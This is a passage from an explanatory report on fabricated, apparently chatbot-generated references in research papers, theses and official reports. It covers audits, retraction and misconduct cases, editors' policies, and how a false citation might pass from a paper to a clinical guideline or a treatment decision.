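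Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search tools and research assistants that generate citations automatically. That is hard to reconcile with the cardiology test, in which models with search invented fewer than one reference in 100. A simpler possibility is that researchers first used chatbots to improve their English and only later trusted them to find sources. No one has tested either explanation.

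Stronger evidence links these references to language models. Zhao and colleagues used the wording of abstracts to estimate how much each arXiv field used AI in writing. Fields with more AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.441), and so did individual papers with more AI-assisted writing. Delays in indexing would not produce this pattern. Bienz and colleagues found no references with non-existent titles at the four conferences they studied in 2021, but found some at all four in 2025. One paper that acknowledged using AI only for grammar also had a genuine reference whose web address ended with a tag showing it came from ChatGPT.

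Paper mills are involved in some cases. Topaz and colleagues found the same two core coauthors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Those papers had 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria, and it's unlikely that one small team worked on all of them. But mills probably don't explain most of the rise. They earn mainly from journal publications, so they have less reason to post on preprint servers, where the rate has also risen. And most of the affected biomedical papers have only one or two fabricated references, which looks more like careless use of a chatbot. The two causes overlap, because a mill can use a language model to write its papers.

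A change in PubMed Central's coverage could have raised the rate of fabricated references there by bringing in weaker journals, but it cannot explain why the rate rose on arXiv and at computing conferences at the same time. Language models are therefore very likely the main cause of the increase, though nobody has measured how much of it they account for.

Language models did not create every non-existent reference. *GhostCite* describes one in a paper from the 2022 USENIX Security conference, held before ChatGPT's release. That paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a paper from a 2021 conference on operating systems. The *GhostCite* researchers checked the complete proceedings and found no such paper.

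The number of new fabrications may fall as models improve. Губайловский reports that the newest models hardly ever invent references, and Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated one. The published data show no fall yet. The *Lancet* audit ends in February 2026, and its last data point is its highest. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of the 2026 ACL conference found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks. Authors wrote most of these papers months earlier, often with older models, so any improvement will take time to appear.

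### False entries in Google Scholar

Even if models stopped inventing references, people would go on copying the ones already invented. When Google Scholar finds a work only in other papers' reference lists, it creates a record labeled "CITATION". Some of these works are real books and articles that are not online, but others never existed. A researcher who searches for an invented title may find such a record and take it as confirmation that the work exists.

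Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one of these records, a non-existent work credited to two real education researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva. Some of the papers citing it have publication dates of 2019 and 2021, which suggests that a chatbot was not the original source. An ordinary citation error could have produced the reference, and the Google Scholar record could then have helped it spread.

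Zhao and colleagues found that, since 2024, more and more of the unmatched references in all four archives have already been listed in Google Scholar as works that other papers cite. Sakai and colleagues warn that an author can therefore pick up a hallucinated reference from a trusted source without using a language model. Many authors may not notice, since 41.5% of the 97 researchers in the *GhostCite* survey said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

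Other indexes may have similar problems. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) describes a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who apparently do not exist. Bienz and colleagues found a conference paper that cited an article missing from the place given in the reference. A document with the same title was on ResearchGate, a site where researchers share their work. It had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

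These records also make future audits less reliable. Topaz and colleagues did not count a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in Google Scholar, and Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if consistent evidence showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title that enough authors have copied, like the Van der Geer entry, could therefore pass as real in both audits.

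## How did known cases arise, and how were they handled?

The audits counted false references but could not show how any of them got into a paper. A few authors have explained this to an editor, an employer or a reporter. Their accounts call for some caution, because authors who asked a chatbot to supply a bibliography may say they only asked it to tidy one.

### Formatting a list of real sources

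On 29 September 2025, *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary by Iftach Shaked of Ariel University and Dan Frenkel of Tel Aviv University on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. The journal retracted it on 6 July 2026. *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; 李 and 梅, 2026) summarises the retraction notice. Shaked and Frenkel had used Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers (PMIDs) into formatted references and had not checked the result. The editors noticed references they could not verify. The list had more than ten entries, and most of them matched no record in public databases.

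A PMID contains no details of the article, so the only way to turn it into a reference is to look up the record. If Copilot skipped that step, it could only make up references that fit the subject. Nobody checked the results, perhaps because the conversion looks like clerical work. PubMed or an ordinary reference manager would have done it without a language model.

If the authors' account is right, they had picked real articles, and the commentary may have relied on sound sources that readers couldn't identify. That would be a reason to print the correct list instead of retracting the commentary. But *PNAS* also objected that the authors had made a figure with generative AI, which the journal forbids unless the software is itself the subject of the research. So it's unclear whether the references alone would have led to a retraction.

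A doctoral researcher at Lund University in Sweden gave a similar explanation for 14 fabricated references in a thesis. According to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*, the citations in the text were correct and only the list at the end was wrong. The researcher denied using AI and blamed stress and reference tools. Reference managers do garble entries, which could explain the wrong DOIs. They are a less plausible explanation for sources that don't exist, since they normally copy records from a database.

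### Polishing text

The false reference that led Topaz to start the *Lancet* audit entered his commentary while he was using a chatbot to polish it. He told 林 that it survived several rounds of revision, even though he knew that chatbots invent references and had checked his list for them.

Naser's control prompts left open whether a model invents references when the user hasn't asked for any. This case shows that it can happen. An author who checks the bibliography and then runs the text through a chatbot again therefore has to repeat the check. Comparing the list before and after would be quicker, since polishing should not add entries.

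### Asking for sources

In September 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article arguing that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care. The journal retracted the article on 28 May 2026, and Retraction Watch (2026) then reported that its only author was a high school student in Massachusetts. According to the retraction notice, *Retraction: Relational accountability in AI-driven pharmaceutical practices* (2026), the student had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources". He had not declared this or adequately verified the references, and several did not exist.

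The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. BMJ Group, which publishes the journal, declined to give details. It isn't clear that any honest reviewer assessed the article, so the case is poor evidence about what honest reviewers miss.

About six weeks later the journal retracted a second article, on the ethics of the Enhanced Games, a sports event that permits doping. Another journal, *Bioethics*, had published a critique pointing out that several of the article's references did not exist. The article's author claimed to have written the text and to have used AI only to understand the sources (*Retraction: Panem, corticoids and circenses*, 2026). Johann Go, a professor who had alerted Leiter to the case, also told him that the author claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, but apparently nobody could find any sign of this on the agency's website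 (Leiter, *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, 2026).

Using a chatbot to "understand" a source can't explain how a nonexistent one got into the reference list, because an author who asks for an explanation of an article already has its title. Either the chatbot suggested the false titles or the author found them elsewhere. The student's account is more plausible on this point, because "identify" suggests that he asked the chatbot for sources.

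The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars for a 2025 plan for its health workforce. In November 2025 *The Independent*, a news site in the province, reported that the plan contained at least four false citations. Deloitte replied that it had not used AI to write the plan, only to support a small number of research citations. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

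Deloitte's wording is vague, but it suggests that staff wrote statements first and then asked AI for sources to cite, as Safrai and Orwig did for their fertility review. Sources found this way can't have informed the statements, so removing a false one doesn't change the text. Deloitte can truthfully say that the corrections don't change its findings, but it remains unclear what those statements were based on.

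In May 2025, a commission under the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found seven cited sources that did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent mental health credited to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who said she had not written it. *The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the reference list contained "oaicite", a marker left by OpenAI's software. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government replaced the references but kept the report's substance.

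After the *PNAS* case, the White House's formatting excuse seems less absurd than it did in 2025, because a chatbot told to format a list can fill it with papers that don't exist. But Shaked and Frenkel could describe the step that went wrong, while the White House didn't describe one. The markers show that someone used OpenAI's software on the references, but they don't show what that person asked it to do.

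### References that came from someone else

Sometimes the person who takes responsibility for fabricated references did not write them. In December 2025 a Springer Nature journal, *China Population and Development Studies*, retracted "Forty Years of Fertility Transition in Hong Kong", about two months after publishing it, because AI had invented some of the cited works. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author was Paul Yip, a senior professor. 李 and 梅 report that Yip asked for the retraction and gave up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. The university said the student would go through its disciplinary procedure.

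The Danish Board on Research Misconduct (Nævnet for Videnskabelig Uredelighed) describes a grant application in its annual report, *Årsberetning 2025*, that contained eight fictitious references made with generative AI and did not mention the use of AI. An outside consultancy managed the application, and the researchers who faced the complaint had not written the sections containing these references.

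An author can also copy a false reference from an earlier paper, as many probably did with the nonexistent works that Google Scholar lists. No author in these cases gave that explanation, but copying may still be common, because a copied reference looks the same as one generated by a chatbot. An author who copied it in good faith may not know it is false until an editor asks for the article.

### Who noticed

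In one of the worst medical cases, 12 of the 14 references in a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* paper on mental health care after bowel diversion surgery did not exist. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, discovered the problem after a colleague asked for help finding two of them. Recent articles are usually easy to find, Waite told Retraction Watch, so she grew suspicious and checked the journal issues in which the two should have appeared. She found different articles there.

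No reader seems to have reported a problem with a 2025 paper on urinary diversion, surgery that gives urine a new route out of the body. Topaz's software found it in the *Lancet* audit, and 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Topaz told 林 that the fabricated references matched the subject closely, carried the names of real specialists and mostly had dates in 2023 and 2024. Recent dates may make a specialist less likely to notice fabrications, because no one can have read everything from the last two years. Such dates made Waite more suspicious because she was trying to get the articles, not judging whether they sounded right.

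Expertise in publishing doesn't prevent the problem either. In May 2026 the two editors and the deputy editor of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references named articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three editors for details. Their answers did not resolve the concerns, so it retracted the editorial on 12 November, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). The editors could not explain how the errors got there.

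Scholars may never learn that invented work has been attributed to them. When *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted a paper in 2026, its editor wrote to all six scholars whom the paper had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praises the editor for this in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) and says she suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

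When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had corrected or retracted only about 45 of the 2,810 affected papers (1.6%). No one, including the publishers, had known about the problem in many of the others, so the low figure reflects how few cases had been discovered more than how publishers respond to complaints.

### Retract or correct?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, took the strictest position in a commentary published with the audit, saying they would retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They argue that authors take responsibility for the whole of a paper when they put their names to it, and that retractions might make other authors check more carefully. 李 and 梅 report that Bauchner also regards making up references as misconduct.

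David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, disagrees. He told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how the reference supports the study's results. In a March 2026 paper, he and Hosseini distinguished critical references from incidental ones. Hosseini's reason is that a critical reference effectively functions as data. In a review that pools earlier trials, an invented trial would add invented patients to the total.

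Topaz agrees with Resnik. He would retract a paper when false references are central to its conclusions, as he thinks they are in the urinary-diversion paper. If there are only one or two and they are incidental, he would correct the paper openly. He thinks many false references are honest mistakes by authors who did not check what an AI tool gave them.

Two hypothetical papers illustrate where the positions differ. The first reports a sound trial of a blood pressure drug, but its introduction cites a fabricated reference for the remark that high blood pressure is common. The second is a review that recommends a dose of the same drug for children based solely on a trial that does not exist.

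| Position | Trial with an incidental false reference | Review with a false critical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Bauchner and Rivara | Retract | Retract |
| Resnik, Topaz | Correct | Retract |
| PLOS, on misconduct only | Depends on intent; the institution decides | Depends on intent; the institution decides |

Everyone who has taken a position on retraction would retract the review. Bauchner and Rivara would also retract the trial, although its data are unaffected and anyone could find a real source for the remark about blood pressure. Doctors would then lose a usable result, and patients would have taken part in a trial whose paper nobody may rely on.

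The best argument for retracting the trial as well comes from a peer reviewer who commented under the Retraction Watch article that a false reference proves the authors did not read what they cite, so there is no reason to trust the rest. This is a fair inference if someone asked a chatbot to write a section with its sources. It is wrong about Topaz, who had checked his references before the chatbot added one, and perhaps about Shaked and Frenkel, who may well have read the articles behind their PMIDs. An editor would therefore need to find out how the false reference got in before using this argument.

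Another commenter asks why journals should treat invented references more harshly than real ones that don't support the claim. The serious quotation errors that Baethge and Jergas counted are far more common than fabricated references, and journals do not retract papers on that scale. Retracting the blood pressure trial but not a paper that misreports the main study on its subject would punish the less harmful error.

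Resnik's rule is harder to apply than the strict rule, because someone who knows the field has to read each paper and decide what its conclusion depends on. The strict rule needs only a search for the title. The second commenter suggests a workable test, which is to remove the reference and see whether the argument and results still hold. This is quick for the blood pressure trial, but two editors could easily disagree about an essay on ethics or a narrative review, where the argument builds on many sources at once.

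Practical Neurology reports that 246 papers in the audit had three or more fabricated references, a manageable number for publishers to start with. Editors can use these counts to decide which papers to read first, but not which to retract, because even a single fabricated reference can be important, as it is in the example review.

Under the strict rule, publishers would also need to confirm each case by hand, because some of the audit's cases are false alarms. If they retracted all 2,810 papers based on the software's results alone, they would withdraw a couple of hundred that contain no fabricated references.

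Retractions could plausibly make other authors check their references, but nobody has tested this, and in early 2026 the record showed consequences for fewer than one in 50 affected papers. More frequent corrections might change habits as much as harsher penalties for the few authors who get caught.

### When does it count as misconduct?

A journal can retract a paper without finding anyone guilty of misconduct. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, treats retraction as a way to correct the literature, not to punish authors. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically class fabricated references as misconduct, because the definition includes intent, which is for the author's institution to judge.

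Many researchers work under rules that cover slightly more than intent. The US federal definition of research misconduct covers fabrication that is intentional, knowing or reckless, and excludes honest error. Most of the argument about chatbots is over recklessness. An author in early 2023 could plausibly not have known that ChatGPT invents sources. By 2026 that is much harder to believe, and someone who knows the risk and still submits an unchecked reference list comes close to being reckless in the ordinary sense.

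Denmark has gone further than most countries in testing when an AI error counts as research misconduct. Its law defines fabrication as the undisclosed construction of data or the substitution of fictitious data. Fabrication is misconduct only if it is intentional or grossly negligent and is of material importance to the research. *When does an AI error become research misconduct?*, published in the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, University Post, compares two rulings from 2025.

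The first case, in February, concerned the grant application with eight invented references. The board ruled that the references counted as fabrication but that the researchers had not committed misconduct. The researchers had not written the sections containing the references, and they had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

In May the board made its first finding of misconduct in a case involving AI. Hans Bonde, a former professor at the university, had submitted a manuscript whose introduction contained ten fictitious passages and references, including a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed them, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. The board gave weight to the number of fabrications and to his long experience as a researcher.

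Bonde accepts that he made a mistake but disputes that it was misconduct. In September 2026 his lawyer, Jonas Christoffersen, asked the board to reopen the case, with a supporting 36-page legal opinion by Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor at the same university. University Post's *Embattled Hans Bonde seeks to reopen landmark AI ruling* (2026) sets out their arguments. Their most far-reaching argument is that background references are not data. Nielsen takes data to mean the things a researcher studies, such as measurements or historical sources. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, replies that the law's preparatory documents call for a broad reading, and he finds it hard to see why fictitious sources should fall outside it.

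Hosseini and Resnik draw a similar distinction. If a critical reference functions as data and an incidental one does not, then under Nielsen's reading an author who invents a trial for a pooled analysis would be guilty of fabrication, but one who invents a remark for the introduction would not. Under Riis's reading both would be guilty of fabrication, and the test of material importance would have to separate the two cases.

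Christoffersen also argues that the error was too minor to count as misconduct. The manuscript was an English version of an article Bonde had already published in Danish, the fabrications did not affect its analysis, and it was never published. He cites a December 2025 ruling in which the board found 38 instances of plagiarism in a doctoral thesis but no misconduct, partly because most of them were in a background chapter. The comparison has some force, because if errors in a background chapter matter less to the research, it is not obvious why errors in an introduction should matter more when a chatbot made them up.

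His claim that such absurd references could never have survived peer review is weaker. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article describes a 2025 paper in *Applied Materials Today* that cites a work by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and at least eight other references that appear to be invented. The commenter searched for reference lists that pair those two names and found more than 300 other suspicious articles. Some of these may cite a real Doe and a real Smith, but at least one journal evidently let the placeholder names through.

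Bonde's state of mind is also in dispute. A doctor and a psychologist stated that he was in a very difficult personal situation when he submitted the manuscript. The board thought that stress should not count, as a general rule. Christoffersen says nobody can judge how negligent a person was without considering their state of mind at the time. The board had already refused one request to reopen the case, in November 2025, because Bonde had offered nothing new.

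Sweden's national board found the researcher behind the Lund thesis guilty of misconduct, though the researcher denied using AI and argued that errors confined to the reference list were neither forgery nor plagiarism. The researcher kept the doctorate because the examiners had already approved the thesis. The board later dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, whose book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references. She denied that any were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes", according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026).

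### Rules and sanctions

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) holds authors fully responsible for everything in a manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit. It also tells them to check references against the original article or a database such as PubMed. This advice is older than chatbots, and following it would have exposed the false entries in most of these cases.

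Denmark's code of conduct for research, updated in January 2026, also calls for authors to disclose AI use, although it isn't legally binding. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* went further in its July retraction notice and called the undeclared use of AI with inadequate oversight a form of misrepresentation. Under that standard, a journal doesn't have to prove that an author meant to invent anything, only that the author used AI, didn't declare it and didn't check its output adequately. But authors who disclose AI use can still submit false references, and disclosure rules don't cover those who copy a false reference from another paper without using AI.

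Taylor & Francis sends manuscripts with suspect references back to their authors. It usually rejects a manuscript if such references make up more than a small proportion of the list or substantially affect the manuscript's integrity. It would probably return the blood pressure trial for correction and reject the review.

The preprint server arXiv punishes the author instead. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone whose submission contains incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check a language model's output, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, arXiv will post the author's work only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. arXiv applies the peer reviewer's reasoning that one unchecked reference makes the whole paper untrustworthy, so the reference's role in the paper makes no difference.

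Leiter wants journals to go further and jointly impose a five-year ban on anyone caught submitting fraudulent AI-generated citations. The ban's scope would depend on what "fraudulent" means. If it covers every false reference that came from a chatbot, the ban would have caught Topaz, who submitted one after checking his list. Limiting it to deliberate invention would require journals to prove intent, which PLOS leaves to institutions. Some reviewers already impose their own bans. The peer reviewer who commented on the Retraction Watch article keeps a private blacklist of authors and journals, with no way to appeal.

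All these rules are easiest to apply to new manuscripts. Topaz and colleagues also want publishers to check papers they have already published, issue corrections or retractions where a false reference compromises the conclusions, and attach warnings that carry over with the reference into other databases. Topaz told 林 that this would be their hardest proposal to carry out. Checking millions of old papers is expensive, no organisation is willing to take charge of it, and researchers gain little by correcting published work.

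## How can a false reference reach a treatment decision?

Publishers have left nearly all the affected papers uncorrected, so other authors can still copy the false references in them. One of those references could slowly reach patients through a review, a clinical guideline and a hospital's treatment pathway. A doctor can also get a newly fabricated reference from a chatbot and act on the answer within minutes. The slow route has many more checks, but a mistake that gets through can affect thousands of people.

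Once false references are in the literature, Topaz told CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, "they will end up in those guidelines". In May 2026 he told MedPage Today that his team was already finding them in systematic reviews and guidelines, according to a copy of the report on the blog Awesome Capital, *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026). He didn't say whether any recommendation depended on one. A false reference in a guideline's background section is embarrassing, but one cited as a trial supporting a recommendation could change what doctors prescribe.

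### From paper to patient

Suppose a chatbot invents a trial in which a new blood thinner, drug B, causes no more bleeding after surgery than the usual drug A. An author cites the trial in a paper, and the paper is published. The table shows what happens to the reference next.

| Step | Usual check | Would the invented trial get through? |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | Peer review and editing | Often, since few reviewers look references up |
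| Narrative review | The author's own reading | Yes, if the author copies the claim without opening the source |
| Systematic review | Database search, full text, data extraction | Very unlikely as a pooled study, possible in the introduction |
| Clinical guideline | Evidence review, committee discussion, consultation on a draft | Unlikely in the evidence tables, possible in the explanatory text |
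| Treatment pathway | Local approval, which varies | Yes, if the pathway's authors rely on the narrative review |
| Treatment | The doctor's judgement about the patient | Yes, since the doctor may never see the reference |

The last check, a doctor's judgement about the individual patient, may not catch a false reference. NICE (2014), the body that writes national guidelines for England, tells professionals to combine its recommendations with their own judgement and a discussion with the patient. A doctor who does this may spot that drug B is wrong for someone with a bleeding disorder, but she has no particular reason to suspect that the trial behind the pathway never took place.

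### Why a systematic review should stop it

There is good reason to doubt Topaz's prediction, because a systematic review needs numbers from each study, and reviewers take most of them from the full text of journal articles. A fabricated reference has no full text to take them from.

The reviewers start by searching databases such as Medline, the main part of PubMed, which has no record of the drug B trial. They might still hear of it from another paper's reference list, a colleague or a stray entry in Google Scholar, but they would then have to get hold of it. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews, lists what to extract, including details that a bibliography entry doesn't contain, such as how the investigators randomised patients, when recruitment began and ended, how many people were in each group and what happened to them.

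Other steps should expose the trial too. Cochrane requires its reviewers to search trial registers, where researchers record trials they have planned or started. Many real trials, especially older ones, are missing from the registers, but an unregistered drug trial dated 2024 ought to look odd. Li and colleagues also urge reviewers to write to the investigators when a report lacks details. The supposed first author would reply that there was no such trial.

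Anyone who tries to obtain a fabricated article will find that it doesn't exist, as the librarian Jessica Waite did in Sheffield. Topaz therefore overstates the problem when he says, in Columbia Nursing's account of the audit, that a guideline developer "has no way of knowing" that the evidence doesn't exist. Corrupted and misattributed references also do little harm at this stage, because reviewers take the numbers from the real study once they have tracked it down.

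Reviewers may exclude the invented trial without reporting it, though. When they can't get an article, they may just record "no full text". Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, excluded 87 records for this reason while collecting retracted trials. There is no sign that any of the 87 were fabricated, but the drug B trial would have been excluded in the same way. It would not affect the review's result, but nobody would tell the journal that printed the reference.

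### What happens when a bad trial does get in

Xu and colleagues studied 1,330 real trials that journals had later retracted, mostly over problems with the data. They found that 312 had already been included in a *meta-analysis*, the calculation in which a systematic review pools the results of several studies. These 312 trials appeared in 847 systematic reviews.

The researchers then repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. The odds of a change in direction were about 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses with ten studies as in those with 20 or more.

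In 68 of the reviews, at least one result changed enough to alter the conclusion, and 157 guideline documents had used evidence from those reviews. Those documents don't necessarily contain bad recommendations, because a guideline can use a review without relying on the result that changed. One of the reviews covered drugs against nausea after surgery. With all 19 trials included, patients had 36% more nausea on droperidol than on granisetron. Without the retracted trials, only three remained, and they showed no clear difference between the drugs. A 2014 guideline from a society of anaesthetists cites the review but doesn't use that result.

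These percentages don't apply to fabricated references, because a retracted trial normally has a full text with tables of results and so passes the check that an invented trial fails. The study is still evidence that guideline panels may well use a false result if it gets into a review.

A fabricated reference can also be detected sooner than a retracted study. CRESS, a French epidemiology research centre, describes a 2025 study of 50 systematic reviews in leading medical journals that had included retracted studies. About three quarters of the reviews came out before the retraction, when a search for retraction notices would have found nothing. But from the day the reference to the drug B trial appears, a search would show that the trial doesn't exist.

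In one respect, an invented trial is harder to deal with than a retracted one. When a journal retracts a real article, databases can mark its record, and Cochrane requires reviewers to look for retraction notices. An invented article has no record to mark, so even if a journal corrects or retracts a paper that cites it, someone who has already copied the reference from that paper will not get a warning.

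### Where nobody has to open the paper

All this protection comes from the requirement that somebody obtain and read the study. Much of the writing that influences treatment has no such requirement. The narrative review is the obvious example, because its author doesn't normally extract data from the sources. Review articles are also more likely than other papers to contain a fabricated reference.

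A *rapid review* leaves out or shortens some steps of a systematic review so that decision makers get an answer sooner, within six months under Cochrane's rules. *Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) advises reviewers to take data from an existing systematic review, where there is one, instead of extracting it from the original studies. One person extracts the data and a second verifies the figures that could affect the conclusion. The second person is supposed to check the full texts, but if the figures came from an earlier review, that check may only confirm that the first person copied its table correctly. The rapid review can therefore repeat an invented trial that the earlier review had already included.

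Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, gives the hypothetical example of a reviewer who uses an AI tool to help find and screen studies. The tool invents some of them, and the finished review reports ten randomised trials with 2,000 patients, though some of the trials never took place. This error would take more carelessness than the description suggests. The reviewer would have to accept the tool's patient numbers and results as well as its titles, since the invented trials have no articles to get them from. A colleague who tried to check a single figure from one of these trials against its source would uncover the problem. Still, a review team that uses one model for both searching and data extraction, and checks neither, has removed the step that makes systematic reviews safe.

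Guideline panels also have to advise on questions that few trials have addressed. NICE's *Decision-making committees* says that NICE uses evidence ranging from scientific research to testimony from practitioners and patients, and that its committees may invite expert witnesses to give additional evidence. An expert who mentions "a trial last year" could be remembering a chatbot's answer. Someone is probably more likely to ask for the paper if the claim is surprising. Guidance that draws on expert opinion is common. Of the 157 documents in the study by Xu and colleagues, 42 were consensus statements and another 12 were position statements.

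Even a guideline with a rigorous evidence review has references outside that review, in passages that explain why the condition matters, what earlier guidelines advised and how the panel reached its recommendations. Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, compared the references of about 20,500 guidelines with a list of retracted papers. They found 107 guidelines that cited papers more than five years after the retraction. They also read a sample of 42 citations that, according to their data, were made after a retraction. Only two expressed any doubt about the cited work, and none mentioned a retraction. The researchers could find no retraction notice for four of the 42, so those papers may not have been retracted. Most of the papers were cited as background or to support claims and recommendations.

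Those panels evidently didn't look up the current record of every article they cited. Some members may have read the paper years earlier and kept a copy, which is impossible with an invented paper. But an author who adds a reference from memory, or from someone else's bibliography, would add the drug B trial just as easily.

Local protocols are probably the weakest point, though the evidence here is thinnest. A few clinicians with little time and no librarian may write a hospital pathway. They will often start from a national guideline, which is the safest option. Where the guideline doesn't cover a question, or leaves the choice of drug to the hospital, they may turn to a narrative review or ask a chatbot. If they ask a chatbot, a single answer could put the drug B trial into the protocol for every patient with the condition, without the trial having passed through a journal, a reviewer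 or a guideline panel.

### Guidance on AI in guideline-making

Guideline organisations know that their own staff use these tools. The Guidelines International Network (GIN) connects more than 100 bodies that write guidelines. In January 2025 it published *Principles for Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Guideline Enterprise*. In it, GIN describes a possible role for AI at every stage from planning a guideline to measuring its effects, and advises developers to learn the limits of each tool and not to treat the use of AI as all or nothing. *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist* describes an addition to a widely used checklist, meant to make teams plan their use of AI beforehand and report it openly.

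The risk depends heavily on the task. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* reports how the panel for the 2024 ARIA guidelines, on allergic rhinitis and asthma, used language models to help decide what questions to ask. The panel eventually prioritized 39 questions, including six it hadn't thought of at first. A poor suggestion at this stage wastes a few minutes of a meeting. If the panel had asked the same models for answers with references, it would have had to look up every reference.

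*AI in Guidelines*, from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, summarises a 2026 workshop on the subject with about 70 guideline developers, researchers and partner organisations. They named hallucination among the main risks and said anything an AI tool produces should be treated as a draft that people must review, verify and sign off. They were more comfortable giving AI structured tasks, such as removing duplicate records or helping with screening, than tasks that need judgement.

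Companies and others that submit evidence to NICE should follow established checklists, use AI only within recognised good practice, and report the risks they identified, according to NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting*. NICE intends to update its guidance using in-house experiments, continually updated reviews and outside consultation (Sonabend-Friend, 2026, *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*).

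These rules are sensible for AI that a guideline team or a submitting company uses itself. They do less to stop the drug B trial, which reaches the panel through someone else's published paper. The panel could disclose every tool it used, verify everything those tools produced, and still copy the reference from a respectable journal. To prevent this, the panel would have to look up every reference in its own document, including those in the background text, wherever they came from.

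### From a question to an order

The fast route starts when a doctor asks a chatbot which blood thinner to give a patient she is about to discharge. Nobody checks her question, so if she leaves out the patient's poor kidney function, the chatbot may give an answer that is wrong for this patient, even if it would be right for most people.

The chatbot then recommends drug B and gives a reference. If it has searched the web, the reference is more likely to lead to the wrong article than to be invented, as in the cardiology reviews. If it hasn't, the reference is much more likely to be invented. No editor or committee sees the answer before the doctor does.

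She is therefore the only person who can check the reference. Searching for the title takes a minute or so and would show that the drug B trial is fabricated, because no database has it. Clicking the link might not show this, since a made-up PMID usually opens some article. Checking whether a real article supports the claim takes longer.

Once she enters the order, prescribing software can warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or an excessive dose, and a pharmacist may review the prescription. These checks compare the order with the patient's record and with standard information about the drug. They would probably catch a tenfold overdose but miss a normal dose of a drug that is slightly worse than the alternative, which is the sort of mistake a plausible but false trial would cause.

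On this route it is also hard to say how much the reference matters. If the doctor believes the answer and never checks the sources, the false claim causes the harm, and she would have made the same mistake if the chatbot had cited nothing. The reference contributes only if it makes her more willing to act, for example because she would have ignored advice that cited no trial. Experiments are needed to find out whether references have that effect.

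### The conditions for harm

On either route, a patient comes to harm only if the claim is false, someone relies on it, the treatment changes for the worse as a result, and nobody corrects the mistake in time.

The first condition often fails. Most of the statements in ChatGPT-4's fertility review were correct, although most of its references were not. If drug B really causes no more bleeding than drug A, a doctor who relies on an invented trial that reports this still reaches the right conclusion.

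There is an exception, because doctors and panels consider the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Many guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence from high to very low. Suppose two small real trials suggest that drug B is safe, and the panel rates the certainty as low. An invented trial with 3,000 patients could raise that rating and turn a cautious suggestion into a firm recommendation. If the small trials turn out to be wrong, more patients will have received drug B than the real evidence justified. In a systematic review, the invented trial would have to get past the full-text check first, but a panel that works by discussion could make the same mistake informally.

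Nobody relies on the drug B trial if a guideline cites it only to say that bleeding after surgery is a concern. The third condition fails when the hospital would have chosen drug B anyway, perhaps because it costs less, or when the two drugs are equally good. A pharmacist, a colleague or a later trial may also correct the mistake before anyone is hurt.

A fabricated reference injures patients only if all the conditions hold, so the number of fabricated references in the literature is a poor guide to the number of injured patients. Most of these references probably hurt nobody, but a single exception could do a lot of harm.

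### How bad could one case be?

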